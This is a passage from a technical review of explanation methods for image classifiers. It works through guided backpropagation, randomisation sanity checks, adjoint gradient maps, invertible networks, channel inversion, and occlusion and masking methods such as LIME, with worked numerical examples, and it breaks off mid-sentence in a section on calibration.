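Several methods older than Shu's also avoid choosing among pre-images by keeping the original photograph. They start from the value of a single unit and carry a signal back to the pixels along the path that the photograph took through the network. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation do this with a modified gradient, and their crisp pictures have no exact relation to the unit's value. Wan and Choe's adjoint method recovers that value almost perfectly. This accuracy does not guarantee a better explanation, because pixel contributions can add up to the unit's value exactly without showing which pixels mattered.

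### How deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the gradient

All these methods start at a unit, often a class score, and multiply by the network's weights layer by layer until they reach the pixels. They differ in what they do at each ReLU. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input when the network processed the photograph, and $R$ the value arriving from the layers above on the way back. The true gradient passes $R$ on if $y$ was positive. Otherwise it passes zero, because a ReLU that is switched off does not respond to small changes. Deconvolution ignores $y$ and passes $R$ on only if $R$ is positive. Guided backpropagation passes $R$ on only if both $y$ and $R$ are positive.

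| $y$ | $R$ | True gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the true gradient determines what to mask from information in the lower layers and the image, whereas deconvolution uses information from the higher layers.

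Dropping negative values is meant to leave only what raises the unit's value, but it also removes any negative $R$ that would have become a positive contribution when multiplied by a negative weight one layer further down. After a few layers, the result is no longer the gradient of the score.

### Why the pictures look so much like the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input image, whichever class score it starts from. The paper first analyzes an untrained network with one convolutional layer of random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores.

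In this network, guided backpropagation rebuilds each patch of the image as a sum of filters. A filter enters the sum only if it responded positively to the patch and has a positive weight in the class score. Suppose a patch has just two numbers and we draw it as an arrow pointing east. Random filters point in every direction, but only those in the eastern half respond positively. Their northern and southern parts cancel in the sum, so it points east, like the patch. If the filters have length 1, the average of those that respond positively is $(2/\pi, 0)$, or about (0.64, 0). Guided backpropagation recovers every patch this way, and therefore the whole photograph.

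The true gradient also keeps the negative weights, so about half of the responding filters enter the sum with a minus sign. The average is zero, and the picture is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this network, because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. Adding max pooling changes deconvolution's result, because the maxima are mostly positive responses and recording their positions has roughly the same effect as the missing condition on $y$. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect match explains the texture-like marks in deconvolution pictures.

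Recovery is easy because the filters are small. A 3 × 3 colour filter has only 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 random filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. With a fully connected layer, all the pixels would have to be recovered at once. In their test on 64 × 64-pixel images, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

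Unlike random filters, the first-layer filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges are removed. Later layers remove more patches, leaving only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues argue that nearly the same patches remain for every class, because the units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar weights. They support this with histograms for two units, which is weak evidence because units with the same histogram can still give weight to different features.

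Nie and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than this step of the theory. For a photograph of a tabby cat, VGG-16's guided-backpropagation pictures for randomly chosen classes were almost identical to the one for the top class, while the true gradient changed greatly. They found the same pattern in measurements on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the fully connected layers random weights, the picture was almost the same as for the fully trained network. Since the fully connected layers turn features into class scores, a picture that barely depends on their weights cannot explain why one class scored higher than another.

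### Tests that randomise the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of experiment into a general test. If a map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, from the class scores down to the first layer. After each stage they remade the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

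Guided backpropagation's map for an image of a junco, a small bird, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the maps also changed for every method it covers that leaves the gradient unmodified.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as positive evidence, which someone could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

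Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. The outline of the bird was still visible in the resulting map after several stages of randomisation, because the photograph is one of the two factors in the product. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But when they took the signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

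Even the pure gradient of an untrained network can trace outlines. In a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In an even patch of sky, all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network, and found them strikingly similar.

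Binder and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that these tests are themselves flawed as a way to evaluate explanations. A method passes if its maps change, so one that drew a new random pattern for each network would pass perfectly. Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. A feature map that responded strongly to the bird still does, and it will probably have a large effect on the scores even when the weights above it are random, so even a correct explanation map might keep much of its shape. This second objection does not account for the failure of guided backpropagation, whose maps were still the same after every layer had been randomised.

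The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer one method over the other. These results are compatible with partial image recovery, because a network that only has to name digits can learn convolutional filters that discard the shapes, and guided backpropagation would then recover only the digits. A network with 1,000 classes probably must keep more of the image, which may be why the same method looks so much worse on ImageNet.

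Failing a randomisation test is good evidence that a map does not explain the learned part of a prediction, at least for the kind of image tested, but passing is much weaker evidence that it does.

### The boxer and the balloon

Wan and Choe tested guided backpropagation on a photograph of a dog and a cat that VGG-16 had labelled "boxer". They gave the guided-backpropagation picture for this photograph to VGG-16 as a new input, and the network labelled it "balloon". They argue that if the network had used the highlighted area to recognise a boxer, it should have recognised a boxer there again. They conclude that it may be wrong to isolate some feature of an image and call it the main factor in a prediction.

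This is a single image, and there is a simpler explanation for the result. A guided-backpropagation picture consists of modified gradients converted into colours, so it is out-of-distribution for a network trained on photographs. The strange label the network gives it is therefore little evidence of what the network used in the original image. The example does show that a picture can look like a convincing explanation to a person and still not be enough for the network to repeat its prediction.

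Wan and Choe's complaint implies that a pattern explaining a prediction should produce the same class, and similar scores, when it is fed back into the network. Their own method instead produces a map that gives the unit's exact value when multiplied by the original photograph. This does not imply that the network would respond to the map as it did to the photograph.

### Gradient times input plus biases

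The method relies on a simple property of ReLU networks. For a given photograph, each ReLU is either on, and passes its input unchanged, or off, and passes zero. Max pooling likewise passes one of its inputs. With these choices fixed, the network up to any unit just multiplies by constants and adds. The unit's value, before its own ReLU, is therefore a weighted sum of the pixels and the biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,x_p \;+\; \sum_l \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_l}\,b_l .$$

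Here $x_p$ is the value of pixel $p$ and $b_l$ is one of the network's biases. The weights in the first sum are the gradient of the unit with respect to the pixels. Wan and Choe call them an "effective hypersurface".

The word "adjoint" refers to how Wan and Choe compute these weights. Suppose a matrix $J$ turns the pixels $x$ into the inputs of a later filter with weights $w$. The filter's output is the dot product of $Jx$ and $w$, which equals the dot product of $x$ and $J^{\mathsf T}w$. The transposed matrix $J^{\mathsf T}$, the adjoint of $J$, thus converts the filter's weights into weights on the pixels. In their first paper, Wan and Choe could do this only for networks without biases. In the second, they treat every bias as an additional input to the network, which gives the second sum.

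A network with two pixels and two ReLUs shows how the sum works:

$$f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 3).$$

At (3, 1), the first ReLU receives 3 and is on, and the second receives −2 and is off. The gradient is (2, −2), so the pixels contribute 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. The bias of the first ReLU contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the total is 6, which is the network's output. At (3, 5), the first ReLU receives −1 and is off, and the second receives 2 and is on. The gradient is (0, −1), so the pixels contribute −5. The bias of −3 contributes +3, and the total is −2, which is also the network's output.

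Wan and Choe tested the method on three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. These were VGG7, ResNet20 and a version of ResNet20 that uses ordinary biases instead of batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel during training. The networks classified between 89.5% and 91.6% of the test images correctly. For 10,000 test images, Wan and Choe compared the values of the units in every layer after the first with the values recovered from the map.

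Wan and Choe computed each gradient after dividing the image and all the biases by eight. This should not change the gradient, because the inputs to all the ReLUs shrink by the same factor and keep their signs. In every layer of all three networks, more than 99.97% of the recovered values were within 1% of the true ones. Wan and Choe attribute the errors to rounding. The calculations for ResNet20 took about 778 hours.

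The result confirms that the algebra and its implementation are correct. It is not evidence of what the networks had learned, since the same equation holds in a ReLU network with random weights.

### What the exact sum leaves open

The map describes the network only for the image it was computed for. In the two-pixel network, the gradient (2, −2) and the bias contribution of 2 are correct at (3, 1). At (3, 10), they would give −12, but the true value is −7 because both ReLUs switch between the two inputs.

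Wan and Choe found the same dependence in their CIFAR-10 networks, where two photographs of ships gave very different maps for "ship". They also added faint noise to a photograph of a horse, choosing the noise so that the network would call the horse a dog. People could not see the difference, but the maps changed considerably, starting in the second convolutional layer. Random noise with the same mean and variance did not fool the network and scattered the maps less. Wan and Choe suggest that this sensitivity explains why networks are so easy to fool. Their results are consistent with that, but do not establish that unstable maps cause the errors, because the noise that changed the maps more had been selected to fool the network.

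They also observed that people cannot recognise the maps. The map for "ship", for example, lacks even the rough outline of a ship. They conclude that the networks decide very differently from human vision. That may well be true, but an unrecognisable gradient is weak evidence for it, because there is no reason why the rates of change of a good ship detector's score should look like a ship.

Another problem is that many maps give the same exact sum. At (3, 1), the pixels have to contribute 4 in total. The gradient (2, −2) does this, but so do (1, 1) and (0, 4). The second pixel lowers the value in the first map but raises it in the other two, and in the last it contributes all 4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and each unit supplies only one equation, so infinitely many maps satisfy it.

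The gradient is a better explanation than an arbitrary vector because it also correctly predicts the effect of a very small change to the image. But other principled methods produce exact sums too. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, often black, to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The resulting contributions add up to the change in the unit's value between the baseline and the photograph.

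The two-pixel network outputs 2 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to (3, 5), the first ReLU is active for the first half and the second for the last two fifths, so the average gradient is (1, −1.4).

| Contribution at (3, 5) | Adjoint method | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0 | 3 |
| Second pixel | −5 | −7 |
| Biases or baseline value | 3 | 2 |
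| Total | −2 | −2 |

Both columns are exact, but only one shows a contribution from the first pixel. The adjoint method assigns it none because a slight change to that pixel would have no effect. The other method measures the effect of setting both pixels to zero, and the first pixel does matter along the way. Neither total shows which of these changes someone who wants an explanation should ask about.

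The contributions depend even on the scale used to record brightness. Suppose the second pixel's scale starts one step higher, so that the old value 1 becomes 0, and the biases change to compensate. The picture that was recorded as (3, 1) is now recorded as (3, 0), and the network computes the same output for it. Before the change, the first pixel contributed 6, the second −2 and the bias 2. Now the first pixel contributes 6, and the second pixel and the biases contribute nothing. A pixel with the value zero never contributes to the sum, even if the network's output depends heavily on that pixel being dark.

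The biases cause a similar problem. They have no position in the photograph, so a heatmap of the pixel contributions leaves them out, even though they supply a third of the total at (3, 1) in the original version. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the outline of the photograph remains visible in a heatmap of gradient times input even when the network is random.

### A classifier that runs backwards

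One could instead avoid the objection to inversion by building a network that loses no information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) did this in *i-RevNet*, before Jacobsen's experiments on combining one image's scores with another's content. Their classifier is bijective up to its last features.

i-RevNet still uses ReLU, but in a place where nobody has to undo it. Each block splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

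$$a' = b, \qquad b' = a + F(b),$$

where $F$ is a stack of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. To run the block backwards, one reads $b$ off from $a'$, computes $F(b)$ again and subtracts it from $b'$. With $a = 5$, $b = 2$ and $F(2) = 7$, the output is (2, 12), and 12 − 7 gives back the 5. At no point does one need the inverse of $F$.

Instead of pooling, i-RevNet moves the four cells of each 2 × 2 square into four separate channels, which halves the height and width of the maps without losing any values. After the network's last block, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels still has as many numbers as at the start, arranged in 3,072 maps of 7 × 7 cells. The network only then averages each map and computes 1,000 class scores.

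The bijective version misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet test images, compared with 24.7% for a 50-layer ResNet with a similar number of weights. A second version, six to seven times larger than the ResNet, matched its 24.7%. This version adds empty channels at the start, so it is invertible only for features that come from an actual image. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a network does not have to discard information gradually to classify well, contrary to a common belief at the time.

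Even a perfect inverse cannot separate the information the network used from the rest. Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, it would return the same photograph, with both animals, whether the network's answer was "boxer" or "tabby". The network selects the information relevant to each answer in the weighted sum after the last invertible layer.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the network's inverse is very sensitive to small variations in many directions, although rounding errors cause little trouble. This makes it hard to explain a class by changing only the features that matter for it and running the network backwards to see which pixels change. A slight edit to the features could change the image a great deal, in ways that have little to do with the class.

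### Channels that each retain the whole scene

If the selection takes place in the final weighted sum, it makes sense to examine the individual channels that enter it. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, mapped individual channels of the deepest layer back to the pixels in four convolutional networks. Each resulting picture showed nearly the whole scene, rather than a single part such as a beak or a patch of sky. The pictures differed in colour, texture and emphasis.

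Shu's method carries a channel's activations back through the transposed matrices of each stage, as Wan and Choe's does. Between stages, a small corrector subtracts the mean of each map, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Without changing the classifier, Shu trained these correctors so that the channel pictures add up to the original photograph when each is weighted in proportion to its channel's average activation. The rescaling makes the pictures legible, but their pixels no longer add up to the unit's value, so the method is not exact in Wan and Choe's sense.

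A class score is also a weighted sum of channels, but with both positive and negative weights. Shu combined the channel pictures using these weights and measured how much of the result's energy, the sum of squared pixel values, fell on the object. For ConvNeXt-Base on photographs of birds, the share was 0.425 for the channels with positive weights, 0.425 for those with negative weights, and 0.722 for the sum of both groups. Objects cover about 40% to 55% of the image area in the two datasets Shu used, so each group alone did little better than a picture with evenly spread energy.

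Cancellation can explain this. Suppose one channel's picture has a strength of 10 in the background and 13 on the bird, another has 10 and 9, and their class weights are +1 and −1. Both pictures contain the whole scene, but the signed sum is 0 in the background and 4 on the bird. Shu writes each channel picture as a shared scene plus a remainder specific to that channel, and argues that the class weights cancel most of the shared scene. In the bird photographs, a single shared picture accounts for 77% of the channel pictures' energy on average. For ResNet-50 on pet photographs, it accounts for 96%.

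If this is right, the evidence for the class would lie in small differences between pictures that look alike, and no channel on its own would show it. That would be a problem for anyone trying to explain a score channel by channel.

But the correctors were trained to reproduce the photograph, which may partly explain why it appears in every channel. At each training step, Shu sampled only eight of the 1,024 channels in ConvNeXt-Base's last layer and rewarded the correctors for making those eight reproduce the whole image. If each channel contributed only one small part of the scene, eight of them would reproduce it poorly. The correctors can only rescale and shift whole maps, so the shapes must come from the classifier's gradients at that photograph. However, those gradients depend on which units the photograph switched on, and guided backpropagation on random networks shows that this pattern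 can supply much of an image.

Shu ran several controls:

- With untrained correctors, the energy in the channel pictures was spread almost as widely as with trained ones, but the scene was gone. On a similarity index where 1 means an identical image, the reconstruction scored 0.014, compared with 0.378 after training. Correctors with random settings scored 0.015.
- With a mild penalty for spreading energy widely, the channel pictures became more concentrated, and the score for the bird photographs rose to 0.472. For the pet photographs it fell slightly, from 0.473 to 0.452.
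- When Shu scrambled the channel pictures in various ways or replaced them with noise, the largest share of energy in a single shared picture was about 15% for birds and 20% for pets, far below the 77% and 96% for the real ones.

The first control shows that the broad spread exists before training, while the recognisable scene appears only with training. The second shows that the extent of a channel's picture depends on the training objective, since a more concentrated set of pictures reconstructed the birds at least as well. The claim that the network itself stores the whole scene in each channel is therefore too strong. The scrambled pictures show that the shared scene is not an accident of the statistics, but they would look the same if the reconstruction training had produced that scene.

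None of the controls replaces the classifier's weights with random ones and then trains the correctors as usual, a test that Adebayo and colleagues would ask for. If an untrained classifier also gave whole scenes in every channel, the finding would be about convolutional networks and how the correctors are trained, and would reveal little about what a classifier learns.

The concentration on the object is harder to attribute to the training, which used neither class weights nor outlines of the objects. But it might not depend on the particular class. Any weights that cancel the shared scene would leave the places where channels differ most, which may simply be where the object is. Shuffling the class weights among the channels, or using the weights of a wrong class, would help show whether the class matters. Shu also reports that in a vision transformer, which lacks the usual convolutional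 layers, the signed sum was not more concentrated on the object than both of its parts. Reconstruction was also poor there, with a correlation of only 0.217 with the photograph, so it is hard to tell whether the transformer works differently or the method works badly on it.

Shu's best evidence that the channel pictures are related to the classifier's decisions comes from removing channels. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, ranked the channels by how much of their pictures' energy fell on it, and used the same ranking for all the test photographs of Birmans. When Shu removed 70% of the channels, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the highest-ranked went first, 0.83 if the order was random, and 0.88 if the lowest-ranked went first. So the pictures contain information about which channels matter for this breed. Whether the tail itself matters is less clear,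 because Shu did not try ranking the channels by another part of the cat, and channels that respond strongly to the tail may also respond to the rest of the fur.

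## Covering part of an image with a grey patch

Shu identified the channels that mattered by removing them from the network. Occlusion removes regions of the photograph instead, usually by covering them with a grey square. Because every pixel needs some value, the network responds to the square as well as to the loss of what was underneath, and the fall in the output does not separate the two effects. Occlusion does measure the effect of a real change, which makes it seem a more direct test than a gradient.

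### Sliding the patch across the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced occlusion to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the original photograph and note its output for the class.
2. Cover a square of the photograph with grey, run the network again, and subtract the new output from the old one.
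3. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has passed over the whole photograph.
4. Draw the results as a heatmap in which the largest falls mark the most important places.

A square 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 positions in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the heatmap takes 169 runs besides the original one. Most pixels then lie under several squares. As Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) write in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, the importance of a pixel $(j,k)$ is the average fall over all the squares $\Omega$ that cover it:

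$$\Phi(j,k)=\frac{1}{|\{\Omega:(j,k)\in\Omega\}|}\sum_{\Omega\ni(j,k)}\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x_\Omega)\big],$$

where $f_c$ is the output for class $c$ and $x_\Omega$ is the photograph with that square covered.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended more on the wheel. Occlusion can therefore correct a mistaken impression from a single feature map.

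Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class, while other researchers use the class score. The two measures can give different results. Suppose a network has two classes with scores of 5 and 3, giving the first class a probability of 0.88. If a grey square raises the second score to 5 and leaves the first unchanged, the probability of the first class falls to 0.50. A map of probabilities would mark the covered region as important for the first class, even though its score did not change.

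### LIME, RISE and learned masks

A single grey square covers one region at a time, whereas LIME and RISE can hide several copies of the same evidence at once, and learned-mask methods search for the best region to hide.

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes the remaining steps. LIME makes about 1,000 altered copies of the photograph, replacing a random selection of superpixels in each with their own average colours. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output for each copy from the list of hidden superpixels, giving more weight to copies with less hidden. LIME takes each superpixel's coefficient in this model as its importance.

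RISE multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks with values between 0 and 1. It then takes a weighted average of the masks, in which a pixel gets a high value if the class probability tended to be high when that pixel was visible.

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed learned masks in 2017. The version in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives every square in a 14 × 14 grid a visibility $m$ between 0 and 1 and looks for

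$$\hat m=\arg\min_m\;\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert m\rVert_{TV}^{\beta}+f_c\big(x\odot m+b\odot(1-m)\big).$$

The first term penalises hiding too much of the photograph, the second penalises ragged masks, and the third is the class output for the masked photograph. The search therefore finds a small, compact region whose removal lowers the output. Du and colleagues mixed photograph $x$ and background $b$ in the same way in their guided inversion, but they looked for the smallest region to keep.

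### One region, three scores

All these methods need a fill value, and the importance of a region depends on it. Suppose a region has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the class score includes that brightness with a weight of 2. Replacing the brightness with a fill value $b$ lowers the score by $2(0.8-b)$. The region's importance is therefore 1.6 with a black fill, 0.6 with mid-grey and −0.4 with white, so the choice of fill can determine whether the region counts as evidence for or against the class.

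Each of these numbers correctly measures how the output would change if the region had a particular brightness. It is a mistake to read any of them as the region's importance in general, because a region that happens to match the fill scores zero, however large its weight.

The name of a fill can also be ambiguous. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average of the training images from every photograph before feeding it to their network. Setting a pixel to zero after that step gives it the average colour, whereas setting it to zero beforehand makes it black. Researchers have tried many other fills. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a 2014 variant that covers the region with random pixel values.

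Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills in LIME, including black and various average colours of the superpixel, its neighbours and the whole image. For one photograph of a band-aid, none of them made LIME rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel. They found that LIME has trouble when the fill resembles the original colour, as expected from the arithmetic, and when the outline of the covered area reveals what is underneath.

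### The patch as new evidence

In the brightness example, the network responds only to the value that the fill adds or removes. A real convolutional network also responds to patterns, and a patch creates some. For example, the filter that subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right gives 0 everywhere on an even wall with a brightness of 200. If a grey square with a brightness of 128 covers part of the wall, the filter gives 200 − 128 = 72 along the square's right-hand side. Later layers then receive a straight vertical edge that was not in the photograph.

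If $f_c(\text{hole})$ stands for the output of a network that could ignore the covered region altogether, the measured fall is

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x_\Omega)=\underbrace{f_c(x)-f_c(\text{hole})}_{\text{lost evidence}}\;-\;\underbrace{\big(f_c(x_\Omega)-f_c(\text{hole})\big)}_{\text{reaction to the patch}}.$$

Occlusion measures only the left-hand side. An ordinary convolutional network cannot process an image with a hole, so nobody can measure $f_c(\text{hole})$ and use it to calculate the two parts.

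Jain and colleagues found that this distortion, which they call "missingness bias", can be very large. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blackened an increasing number of squares. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Across 10,000 photographs with half the squares blackened at random, its predictions concentrated on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of each photograph blackened, its predictions had little to do with the original content. Many predictions changed even when they blackened the least important squares first.

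They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and processes the tokens as a set. It can run without the tokens of the hidden squares, so no fill is needed. With tokens missing, ViT-S mostly kept its original answer or switched to a related class.

The comparison does not show that convolution alone causes the bias. ViT-S also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received blackened pixels, though not as well as it did with missing tokens. Training also matters, since the bias shrank considerably when Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half the squares blackened. Scattered black squares are also an unusually misleading pattern because they resemble a crossword. The bias was weaker with very large squares, so a single grey square like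 the one Zeiler and Fergus used probably does less harm.

LIME hides scattered regions in every copy, so it is exposed to the full effect. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the most important squares for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed hardly more than random maps would. For ViT-S the maps agreed perfectly, but the method used no fill colour that could change them, so the agreement is not evidence of their quality.

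Klotz and colleagues give an example from remote sensing in which the patch raised the output. Their network gave an aerial photograph a probability of 0.90 for "agricultural land". After they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the probability rose to 0.99. The occlusion map would therefore give that part an importance of −0.09, which counts it as evidence against "agricultural land". With most of the pixels black, the probability was still 0.38.

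Klotz and colleagues attribute the result to the black fill. They also note that farmland filled much of the scene, so plenty of evidence remained outside the rectangle. This can explain why the probability did not fall, but hardly why it rose. The rise more likely comes from the patch, although one photograph is not enough to be sure. The problem may be worse for satellite images with additional wavelength bands. For example, a value of zero in a thermal band has no physical meaning.

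### Blur and masking inside the layers

Blurring the region instead of blackening it avoids hard edges and foreign colours. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with a strong blur, the bias in ResNet-50 decreased but did not disappear. However, blurring leaves information behind, and they could still roughly tell what many of the photographs showed when the whole image was blurred. If a network recognises a lemon mainly by its yellow colour, blurring the lemon will barely change its output, and the heatmap will wrongly show the lemon as unimportant.

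In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) try to give a convolutional network something like the transformer's ability to leave out regions of an image. Their method, layer masking, passes a mask through the network alongside the image. Before each convolution, it fills the hidden cells next to the mask's edge with the average of their visible neighbours, to avoid a sudden jump in the filters' input. After the convolution, a cell counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. At the end, the network averages each feature map over the visible cells only.

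They tested the method on ResNet-50 without retraining it. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the area under the accuracy curve as more of the photograph disappears (higher is better). The last two describe LIME maps for 512 photographs. One gives the accuracy after graying out the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest (lower is better), and the other gives the map's agreement with the object's outline.

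| What replaces the hidden region | Accuracy area, random 16 × 16 squares | Accuracy area, random superpixels | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 squares | Agreement of LIME with the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.395 | 0.701 | 0.020 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.463 | 0.609 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.334 | 0.250 |

The gain is largest for scattered squares, where the crossword effect is strongest. Accuracy after removal is the more useful of the two LIME results, because agreement with the object measures plausibility. It is also fairly convincing, because the map made with grey did not do best even though the test used grey as the fill.

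Balasubramanian and Feizi also studied how a mask's shape can reveal the object it hides. If someone blackens a pair of sunglasses exactly along its outline, the network may still recognise sunglasses from the black shape. They compared an object-shaped mask with the same mask cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the intact shape and the highest with the broken one, so the network made less use of the shape. The mask's colour also caused errors. ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the bird was blackened.

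Layer masking requires access to the network and a new version of each of its layers, so it loses a main attraction of perturbation methods. The modified network also does not compute quite the same function as the original. The benefit of layer masking depends on how the network was trained. For a ResNet-50 that had seen many grey patches during training, greying out or blackening the object gave average accuracies comparable to or higher than layer masking did, although the network still relied on the shape of the mask for some classes.

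### Filling the gap with generated content

Generative inpainting uses a second network to fill the covered region with content that matches its surroundings. Lindl and colleagues added an inpainting network called LaMa to LIME and named the result LILI. For the photograph of the band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, which the eight simple fills had failed to do.

They first measured how far the altered images were from real photographs, using a standard distance between the features of two sets of images. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for ordinary LIME and 56.5 for LIME-G, an older method that uses a different inpainting network. On this measure, LIME-G's generated content was less realistic than flat patches of average colour.

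The maps themselves improved only a little. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 photographs to a rectangle around its most important superpixels and checked whether the network still recognised the class. The average score, where lower is better, was −1.82 for the best version of LILI and −1.63 for LIME, a small difference given that the middle half of the scores spanned about 1.1. Repeated runs of LILI agreed with one another slightly less than those of LIME (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an explanation took about 12 seconds, compared with about 4 for LIME.

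Inpainting also changes the question. With an inpainting model $q$, the importance of a region becomes

$$f_c(x)-\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q(r\,\mid\,\text{rest of } x)}\big[f_c(\text{rest of } x,\;r)\big],$$

the difference between the output for the actual region and the average output for the contents $r$ that $q$ might generate in its place. In the brightness example, a model that fills the region with a brightness of 0.75 gives it an importance of $2(0.8-0.75)=0.1$. The weight is still 2, but the surroundings made the region easy to predict.

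The heatmap therefore depends on what the inpainting model learned from its training images. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone masks a dog's snout, the model may draw another snout. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the snout appears unimportant even if the classifier relies on it completely. An inpainting model trained on ordinary photographs would probably replace the copyright tag in the horse pictures with grass, and the heatmap would correctly mark the tag. If the model had been trained on the tagged pictures, it might put the tag back, and the heatmap would not mark it.

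With LILI, for example, the mask on a photograph of rose hips left thin slivers of the fruit visible at its edge, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. Lindl and colleagues solved this by enlarging every mask by a few pixels, but that also removes parts of neighbouring superpixels.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to test a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. When they replaced the seals with ice or water in 44 photographs, the detector found nothing in 36 of them. When they placed the original seals on 15 new backgrounds, including offices and cities, it missed them in only 42 of 660 images. These results are good evidence that this detector depends much more on the seals than on the scenery. They do not show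 which part of a seal it uses, because the edits removed whole animals.

A third edit was meant to replace the seals with boats. In 24 of the 44 attempts, Stable Diffusion removed the seal and drew no boat. The detector still identified 10 of the 20 plausible boats as seals. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. They may be right, but Stable Diffusion drew those boats inside seal-shaped masks, and some pairs of similar-looking boats produced opposite results. It would be worth testing the detector on photographs of real boats before accepting this explanation.

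### Recalibrating the network for altered images

Another option is to keep the crude fill and correct the network's probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Many networks lose this property on out-of-distribution images. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that this directly distorts perturbation-based explanations, which are calculated from the network's probabilities for such images.

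Their argument concerns the average value of a set $S$ of visible features, which they define as the reduction in the network's loss compared with hiding everything. For the usual classification loss,

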